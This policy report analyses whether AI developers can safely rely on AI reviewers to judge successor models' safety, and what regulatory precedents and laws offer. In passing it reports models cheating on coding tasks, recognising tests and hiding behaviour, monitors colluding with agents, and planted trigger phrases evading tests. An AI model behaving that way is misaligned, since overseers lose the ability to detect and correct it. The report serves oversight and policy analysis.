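*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that a safety judgment usually combines many studies, and that the way a reviewer combines them can introduce an error that none of the studies contains. It also argues that AI research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for safety even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

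In one possible plan, each generation of AI agents studies the safety of the next. Every round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 99 of every 100 models rated 99% likely to be safe are safe. If the estimate is high enough, the new generation starts work, which includes helping to assess its successor.

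Such an assessment depends on judgments that people are poor at checking. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the opportunity to do serious harm just to see whether it would. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much a good score reveals about the real danger. In most sciences, later experiments expose bad judgments like these, but here the correction might come only after a dangerous model is already in use.

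Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to see than errors in human research. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones people overlook. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer looking for typical human errors might never check the file names. AI agents can also produce more research than anyone can read, and future systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

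Adding up results is dangerous when they share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the chance that the model is scheming starts at 50%. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the ten papers are independent and all reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and even a hundred more reassuring papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

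Combining papers would be easier with only a few key ones, but someone would have to trust whoever selected them. If an AI system made the selection, the reviewer would again be relying on its judgment.

Bowkis and colleagues argue more convincingly about combining evidence than about whether AI research is worse than human research. They give examples of bad behavior, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but they don't compare error rates in AI and human research. They also accept that people make undetected errors and that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. But the ten papers would be misleading even if people had written them. An outside reviewer whose AI system learned from the same research literature might well accept the same theory without question.

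### Using different models

Using another developer's model to read the evidence probably helps most against deliberate deception. If someone had trained a secret loyalty into one company's model, a competitor's model would be unlikely to share it. Pistillo and colleagues also mention that monitors could collude with the agents they watch, which seems less likely between unrelated models.

The benefit is smaller for honest mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. That combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different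 one. The study is weak evidence because it has a single author, has not been peer reviewed, and includes some records that Song could not verify.

In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than two from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. A competitor's model can therefore share any mistake that comes from common training text, similar training methods or a theory that the whole field accepts.

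Another option is an older model that people have used for years without trouble or that is too weak to scheme effectively. It may also make different mistakes from newer models. Li and colleagues improved small panels by replacing one or two of the six most accurate models with models ranked 15th or lower. This helped because the top models largely duplicated each other.

A weaker second checker can catch more of the faults the first one misses than a stronger one would, if its errors are different enough. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of faults. If the second also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. If the second misses 30% but the correlation is only 0.1, together they miss about 4.4%. Nobody has shown that older models achieve such a low correlation on safety work, and an older model from the same developer may share much of the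 first checker's training data.

An older model also can't recognize a fault it doesn't understand. METR has tested how the relative strength of an agent and its monitor affects detection. A fixed monitor falls further behind with every new generation of agents, and it may also raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues point out that a model used as a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself, so an old model may underrate a more capable successor.

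### Reading without AI, and planting faults

People can read a random sample of the evidence without any AI ranking or summary. The sample is most useful if it comes from material the AI reader has already cleared. If people read 300 cleared transcripts and find no faults, the true share of faulty ones is probably below 1%. That would mean fewer than 20 faulty transcripts among 2,000 from the successor's most important tests, but it could still mean several hundred thousand among the 50 million or more that one company's agents may produce in a week.

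People who check a sample of transcripts are therefore likely to find common faults but miss rare ones. They also miss patterns that show only across many transcripts, such as an agent gradually steering research away from a topic. And if Bowkis and colleagues are right, training on human approval teaches an AI to make errors that people tend to overlook.

Planted faults can test a company's monitors, and they can also measure how much two checkers' blind spots overlap. Suppose each checker misses 20 of 200 planted faults. If their errors are independent, about two faults should get past both. If 11 do, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the second checker adds much less protection than it seems to. A reviewer could run this test on its own AI reader and the company's before starting work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version for whole bodies of research, in which one team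 hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them.

The measurement covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. If an AI system invents the faults, it may leave out the ones a similar system would miss. People and models from several developers should therefore contribute some of the faults.

### Proof, where it is possible

Formal proof avoids much of this difficulty, because a simple program can check each step without judging whether the argument is persuasive. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote, but nobody has to read it to know whether the final proof is valid.

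People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If the specification in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been wrong, all 27 programs could have followed it and failed together. Similarly, a correct proof of the wrong claim would mislead every reviewer who accepted it.

Proof is useful for narrow parts of a safety case. Engineers might prove, for example, that the software controlling access to an agent's logs never lets the agent change them, assuming that the hardware works as described. They can't currently prove that a model isn't scheming, because nobody has a mathematical definition of scheming that covers every form it might take. The judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most are the ones a program is least able to verify.

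### Publishing the reviewer's own AI use

In the earlier example, three independent reviewers each erred 10% of the time and any one of them could stop a plan, so only 0.1% of unsound plans got through. Suppose instead that all three read the evidence with the same AI model, and that on half of the plans they adopt its verdict, which is also wrong 10% of the time. About 5% of unsound plans would then get through, roughly 50 times as many, and the executive would still see three favorable reports for each one.

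She could tell the difference only if the reviewers disclosed how they had worked. Goel and colleagues call for reporting how similar models are when one oversees another. Reviewers could give the same one-page account that companies would give of AI's part in their conclusions, and also name who supplied the models. They could also publish how many planted faults got past both their own AI reader and the company's.

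Disclosure does not by itself remove blind spots, and it may not even reveal them, since two models with different names can make nearly the same mistakes. A developer that knew in advance which model would read its transcripts could also tune its own system to do well in that model's reviews, perhaps without meaning to. Reviewers can reduce this risk by choosing the model late and publishing the details after they finish.

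## What can be learned from how regulators approve safety-critical software?

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices, nuclear plants and automated vehicles have long had to decide whether the public can safely depend on software, usually using evidence from the company seeking approval. They can refuse approval, which METR cannot do at Anthropic. Each field has its own way of handling evidence that falls short of proof.

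### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new type of aircraft, including its software. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), manufacturers can meet the software rules by following DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard, though they may propose another method.

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the consequences of a failure, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains. Software must meet 71 objectives if its failure could crash the aircraft, and 26 if its failure could cause only minor trouble. The manufacturer must trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and people other than the programmers must do many of the checks on the most critical software. After a change, the manufacturer must analyze what the change affects and repeat the relevant checks.

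All this is evidence of how carefully a company worked, not of how often its software fails. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard, which gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

The FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to confirm compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives.

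### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which affected its handling, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), Boeing first intended MCAS to activate only in steep turns at high speed, but changed this during development. The final version also worked at low speed and could move the aircraft's tail surface much further. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set off MCAS repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

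The House Transportation Committee (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, traced the crashes partly to information the FAA never received. Boeing had not classified MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought more FAA scrutiny. It assumed that pilots could handle a malfunction, although most of them didn't know MCAS existed. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

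The committee also found regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In several cases, FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work, and 49% believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed.

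Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and a survey of opinions can't establish how often managers gave in. But an international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded in 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. An AI company could likewise follow every step of its procedure and still approve a dangerous model.

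Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf. The FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. It returned part of that job in September 2025, which shows that a regulator can adjust delegation gradually.

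If a government let AI developers certify their own models, the developers' employees would be in the same position as Boeing's representatives. If those employees deferred to an AI system, the government might be relying on evidence that no independent person had examined.

### Medicine

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company IDx to sell software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. This is one of the closest legal precedents for a deference decision, since a clinic may act on the software's judgment without forming its own.

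The permission covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and only images from one model of camera. The software rejected images of poor quality. For other images, its only possible outputs were instructions to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in 12 months.

IDx had enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had complete results. Specialists at a separate reading center used more detailed images to determine who had the disease. The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial, but with so few sick patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 82%.

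The FDA accepted software for detecting diabetic eye disease that missed about one in eight patients who had it. That was reasonable because many people with diabetes weren't getting eye examinations at all, and a patient whose disease the software missed would normally be tested again a year later. An AI system that wrongly approved its successor might not have a later opportunity to catch the mistake.

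A manufacturer normally needs fresh approval for a significant change to such a device. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It might propose retraining the software on images from a second camera, and promise to release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 87% on images the software has never seen. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make that change without asking again, but anything outside the plan needs a new application.

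### Nuclear plants

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements such as pressure or temperature leave the safe range. Plants usually have several identical channels, so that the system still works if one fails. But when the channels run software, they all run the same program, so one bug can disable them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and correlated errors among AI reviewers are the same kind of problem.

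The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a policy on shared faults in digital protection systems since 1993. A company seeking a license for such a system must consider what would happen if a shared fault occurred during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the company must provide a different means of performing it that the same fault is unlikely to affect. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that don't depend on the protection computers. In 2023 the commission relaxed the policy somewhat by accepting arguments that a particular shared fault poses too little risk to need a diverse backup.

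Once a plant is running, its operator may make minor changes without the commission's approval. The operator needs approval first if a change would more than minimally increase the chance of a malfunction, or could cause a malfunction with a new kind of result.

British regulators have also required backup systems that differ in kind from the main system. The Sizewell B nuclear plant backs up its computerized protection system with one that contains no software, and regulators' objections led the designers of the later UK EPR to add a non-computerized backup. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that Sizewell B's protection had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and that the requirement for the proposed EPR was a hundred times stricter.

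Adding a backup makes very low failure rates look achievable. If a computer system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup fails once in 1,000, both should fail together once in 10 million demands, but only if their failures are unrelated.

Nuclear engineers therefore prefer a backup that is simpler than the main system and works in a different way. A second large AI model would not be that kind of backup. For the executive, the equivalent might be a fixed rule that the successor gets no internet access until people have repeated certain tests by hand.

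### Automated vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorize a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorized vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorization, and withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so the system has little record to judge.

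National authorities approve vehicles under United Nations rules, and many participating countries recognize one another's approvals. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways while the driver does something else. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h and since 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h. The approving authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety and has the car tested on a track and on the road. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must work out whether each software update affects the approval. Negotiators scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. Because new UN regulations take at least six months to come into force, Regulation 157 remains the main binding UN rule on automated driving for 2026. The United States does not take part in this approval system and lets manufacturers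 certify their own vehicles.

California requires permits for driverless cars, and the case of Cruise, owned by General Motors, shows why the power to suspend those permits matters. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging.

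Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Lawyers it hired to investigate concluded that Cruise had tried to, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. They also concluded that staff had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators. The state could act within about three weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate, but the state still depended on Cruise for the evidence.

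### How much testing can prove

None of these regulators can simply test software until they know it is safe enough. The difficulty is clearest for the most critical aircraft systems, which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

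Suppose software fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule.

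| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a single copy of a program that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and someone has no other reason to trust it, they should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing.

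For the rule to hold, Ladkin and Littlewood also require that the test present inputs exactly as often as real use does and that the testers notice every failure. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If the test records never include that combination, millions of failure-free hours reveal nothing about what happens when a user enters it by accident. A trigger phrase planted in an AI model would escape testing in the same way. A bad repair can also make a program worse than it was, and only another long run would reveal this.

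AI developers may have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run millions of tests quickly. Three million tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above one in a million. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they noted that cheap computing had already made very long tests feasible for other software. The limiting factor then becomes whether the test setup and the method of identifying failures can be trusted. If an AI system grades the three million tests and overlooks one kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

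Judgments about whole models are also too rare for this approach. To show with 95% confidence that an AI reviewer is wrong about fewer than 1% of successor models, a developer would need about 300 correct verdicts in a row, which would take 25 years at one release a month. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that suits a shorter record. After n successes in n independent trials, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten correct verdicts out of ten, the chance that the next is wrong would be one in twelve.

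### What AI developers could copy

The most useful practice to copy is approving software for a defined scope. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to state which respects and conditions it covers. The FDA's approval of ophthalmology software covered one judgment, for one group of patients, with one camera. Permission for the executive's AI reviewer could be as specific. It might allow the reviewer to judge whether a successor follows instructions on coding tasks, but not whether it is scheming, and it might end if the successor gained tools that the reviewer had never assessed.

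Change control carries over almost as well. A plan like the FDA's could let a developer make its reviewer faster or cheaper without new approval, as long as the reviewer still caught 95% of the planted faults in a test set that outsiders kept secret. A newly trained reviewer would need new approval. The plan should also cover changes in how the developer uses the reviewer, since MCAS became much more dangerous when Boeing extended it to new flight conditions.

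Incident reporting is most valuable when it includes near misses. The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem, and the crew regained control by cutting power to the part that MCAS was moving. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out that step, so the next crew never learned of it. Similarly, if the executive's staff noticed that the AI reviewer had missed a serious fault, they should report the miss even if they fixed the fault before it caused harm.

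Someone also needs the power to withdraw a permission. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, but China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded it. A captured or slow regulator does less damage when other regulators can decide for themselves. Withdrawal is practical only if there is an alternative. Airlines had other aircraft, but a developer that had let its human safety reviewers go could not easily do without the AI system that replaced them. The permission could require the developer to keep enough human reviewers to take over from the system.

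### What doesn't carry over

Aircraft software starts from written requirements, and the DO-178C standard lets an inspector trace each one to the code. Nobody has written a complete specification of how to judge a successor model's safety well. Even if someone did, an inspector couldn't trace each requirement to lines of code, because the reviewing model's abilities come from training.

There is also no agreed way to tell whether an AI's safety judgment was correct. IDx could compare its diagnostic software with specialists who had better images. Testing an AI reviewer with planted faults covers only the flaws that people already understand. For a new model that might be scheming, no group of specialists can supply the right answer. This is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a specification, because regulators can approve a device they don't fully understand if they can measure how well it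 works.

The hardest difference to deal with is that some AI models recognize tests and change their behavior. A reactor's protection system doesn't do this, but the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. It detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. US regulators certified the cars for years before researchers measured their emissions on the road in 2014. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during ordinary work, but this is less reliable than measuring emissions. A car's software can't make a gas analyzer misread the exhaust, whereas monitoring an AI model depends on someone recognizing bad behavior that the model may be hiding.

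AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The 737 MAX was a revision of a design first certified in 1967, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. A licensing process that took years would approve models that developers had already replaced.

### Who benefits from licensing

Companies sometimes ask for regulation because it keeps competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. When Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate in 2023 that an agency license powerful AI, critics suspected that OpenAI would gain from it, and critics have the same suspicion about the AI bills now pending.

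Fixed costs are much of the reason the argument is persuasive. A $5 million application would take 0.025% of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. Being first can add to the burden. In a 2017 study of US medical devices, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the approval process than the next one.

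But the eye-disease software is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. IDx, a small company from Iowa, won the first approval of its kind ahead of much larger technology firms. Its approval also created a category that later products could use, and a competitor obtained clearance by a simpler route in 2020. A license with clear, public criteria can help a newcomer show customers that its product works.

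The effect on competition also depends on what needs a license. If companies needed one only for deferring to AI on safety judgments, a small developer could avoid the requirement by having people make those judgments. That is a much lighter burden than needing permission to train any model. Licensed companies could still check and release models faster than their smaller rivals, but the government could reduce that advantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue and accepting shared evidence about widely available AI reviewers.

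Regulatory capture is harder to prevent than high fees. There are only about five leading AI developers, so a regulator would depend on them for information and experienced recruits, much as the FAA depends on Boeing. The House Transportation Committee documented FAA managers overruling their own specialists. To address this failure, a rule could require an AI regulator's managers to publish their reasons, with trade secrets removed, when they overrule specialists. A determined manager could still overrule them, but outsiders would know that the specialists had disagreed.

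## What powers do governments have to approve or stop such a decision?

As of December 2026, no government requires a developer to get permission before it relies on an AI system's safety judgments. The executive can defer to the current model without telling any official, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the 737 MAX, though that approval was flawed. The table shows what officials could do about her decision under laws already in force.

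| Jurisdiction | Learn of it beforehand | Demand evidence | Impose conditions | Halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Only by asking | Yes, about models on the market | Yes, for models on the market | Can have a released model withdrawn, but probably can't stop internal reliance |
| United States (federal) | Only if the company volunteers it | No routine power | No | No |
| California | Perhaps, from confidential summaries | Only when investigating a breach of the law | No | No |
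| United Kingdom | Only if the company volunteers it | No | No | No |
| China | Perhaps, when a company registers a public service | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services |

### The European Union

Outside China, the European Commission has the broadest powers over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, when the information is insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models). Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine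 a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't require a developer to announce that it is deferring to an AI system. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ computing operations. Officials may therefore learn of a successor model before its release, but they would still have to ask who will judge its safety.

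It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a developer's obligations don't apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

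If a company sells its current model in Europe but not the successor, the Commission could ask about the current model, including its work as a safety reviewer, but it probably couldn't forbid the company to use the successor on its own research computers. A company that never sold its reviewer might argue that the reviewer was only a research tool. The Commission could reply that a reviewer is essential to providing a product if the company sells nothing without its approval. This argument is strong when the reviewer approves releases, but much weaker when it approves a successor that stays inside the company. A court may have to settle the question.

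### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has no statute aimed at the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Security Institute employs the kind of specialists a regulator would need, and several developers have let it test models before release. But the institute relies on developers' agreement and has no power to refuse approval.

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The assessments focus heavily on content, such as political speech, and the rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Under these rules, a Chinese developer could therefore defer to an AI reviewer internally without seeking approval. But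 the government can also pressure companies in ways that no published rule describes, so its actual power may be greater than the law indicates.

### What American officials can do now

The closest thing to a federal AI regulator is CAISSI, a center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of their models and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its listed tasks do not include approving or stopping a model. Its tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and it is much harder to demonstrate that an AI system judges its successor poorly than that it can hack a server.

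CAISI also has to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties are awkward for a body that might have to report bad news about an American model.

A president could demand more information than CAISI can. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A later president could try to revive it, but the order only required reports, so it would not let an official refuse permission.

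In California, developers might mention a deference decision in the confidential summaries they send the state under SB 53, but they don't have to. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order N-9-26 directed state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. Such an order instructs state staff and can't by itself create new duties for private companies. The Government Operations Agency's recommendations, completed in November, include emergency shutdowns of dangerous models, but the state can't order these unless the legislature gives it that power.

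### Four bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several new federal powers, but Congress has enacted none of them. Four bipartisan bills bear most directly on the executive's decision. They are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan.

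| Bill | Introduced | Trigger | Proposed authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Commerce could suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | A serious incident that has already happened | Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
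| Risk Evaluation Act | 29 September 2025 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy could demand code and data, and developers that didn't take part in testing could not release the model | At least $1 million a day |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | August 2026 | A voluntary agreement on federal testing | NIST could ask how much of the research AI did | None |

The FRONTIER Act would give officials the most ways to learn of the executive's plan. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a reviewer licensed by the department. The reviewer would examine how the company governs itself and uses its models, and would report to the department at least every six months.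 A decision to rely on AI for safety judgments is a matter of governance, so a good reviewer would ask about it.

The reviewer would have to judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. That is partly a value judgment, and the bill would give it first to a private organization. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond to the reviewer's recommendations, but the bill itself does not require it to follow them.

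The Secretary of Commerce would have the real power to stop a model. A first emergency order could take effect without warning if there were no time to give one, and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a 90-day order and renew it based on new findings. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might tolerate a fine of $10 million a day for a while, but the prison sentence would probably worry the executive more than the fine.

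This power isn't well suited to deference, because the Secretary would have to find that using or developing a particular model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and under deference no person has independently found out whether the model is dangerous. If there were enough evidence of danger, however, an order could set conditions, such as allowing the successor onto the company's computers only after people had repeated certain tests. The order would also cover later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

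The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their models down, but officials could order a shutdown only after an incident. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A bad AI reviewer might cause no such incident before the successor it wrongly approved was in use.

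Incidents during structured testing don't trigger the bill's emergency power either. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of mandatory shutdown controls. But that attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the power didn't apply. In other ways the trigger is too broad, because a model that pursues any goal its developer didn't intend would count as out of control. Taken literally, that includes a coding agent that cheats on an ordinary task.

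The Risk Evaluation Act looks most like licensing, but developers would only have to take part in the tests. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). A developer that had handed all of this over could release the model no matter how badly the model did on the tests. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deployment would not stop the executive from using the successor internally.

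Only the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act directly addresses how much AI research people have reviewed. Under the bill, NIST could sign an agreement to test a model before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind it AI had done, including an estimate of how much was done without human review. Whitesides' office, in a press release titled *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, quotes him as saying that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how fast this research is being handed over to AI. The bill would give the government more information, but a developer that didn't want to disclose it could refuse to sign, and NIST would then lose the chance to test the model under such an agreement.

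A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than these four. MeriTalk reports that it would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate the technology.

### Matching oversight to an agent's independence

Three of the four bills define which models they cover by computing power or its price, and the fourth leaves the choice to NIST's director. Computing power is easy to measure, but it doesn't show what a company lets a model do, and the same model could be used to correct spelling or to approve its own successor.

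In their October 2026 paper for the research organization RAND, Sarma and colleagues classify the ways in which AI contributes to its own improvement and look for policies that would work whether progress is fast or slow. They find that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But they already consider research agents a security problem, because the agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helped to build.

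A regulator could use categories like these to set stricter oversight for more independent agents. An agent that fixes code under supervision might need only the company's ordinary security checks. If an agent chose its own experiments, the company might have to report regularly to officials. An agent whose verdict could clear a successor for use might need an outside review before anyone relied on that verdict. The executive's plan would then face the strictest rules because of what it let the current model decide, even if that model was no larger than others.

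This approach would rely on companies to describe their own agents, so a developer could call its reviewer "advisory" even if nobody had ever rejected its advice. Officials would need evidence of what happens in practice, such as how often people override the reviewer when testers plant a flawed recommendation.

### Federal or state law

Nearly all the binding American rules for the largest AI developers come from the states, but the federal government may take that role away from them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Governor of California's response, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), lists the state's rules for the most capable models among the laws under threat. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, but Congress can override them.

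Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have required of developers. It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt laws already in force, though the ban on enforcement suggests that it wouldn't. State attorneys general could still receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

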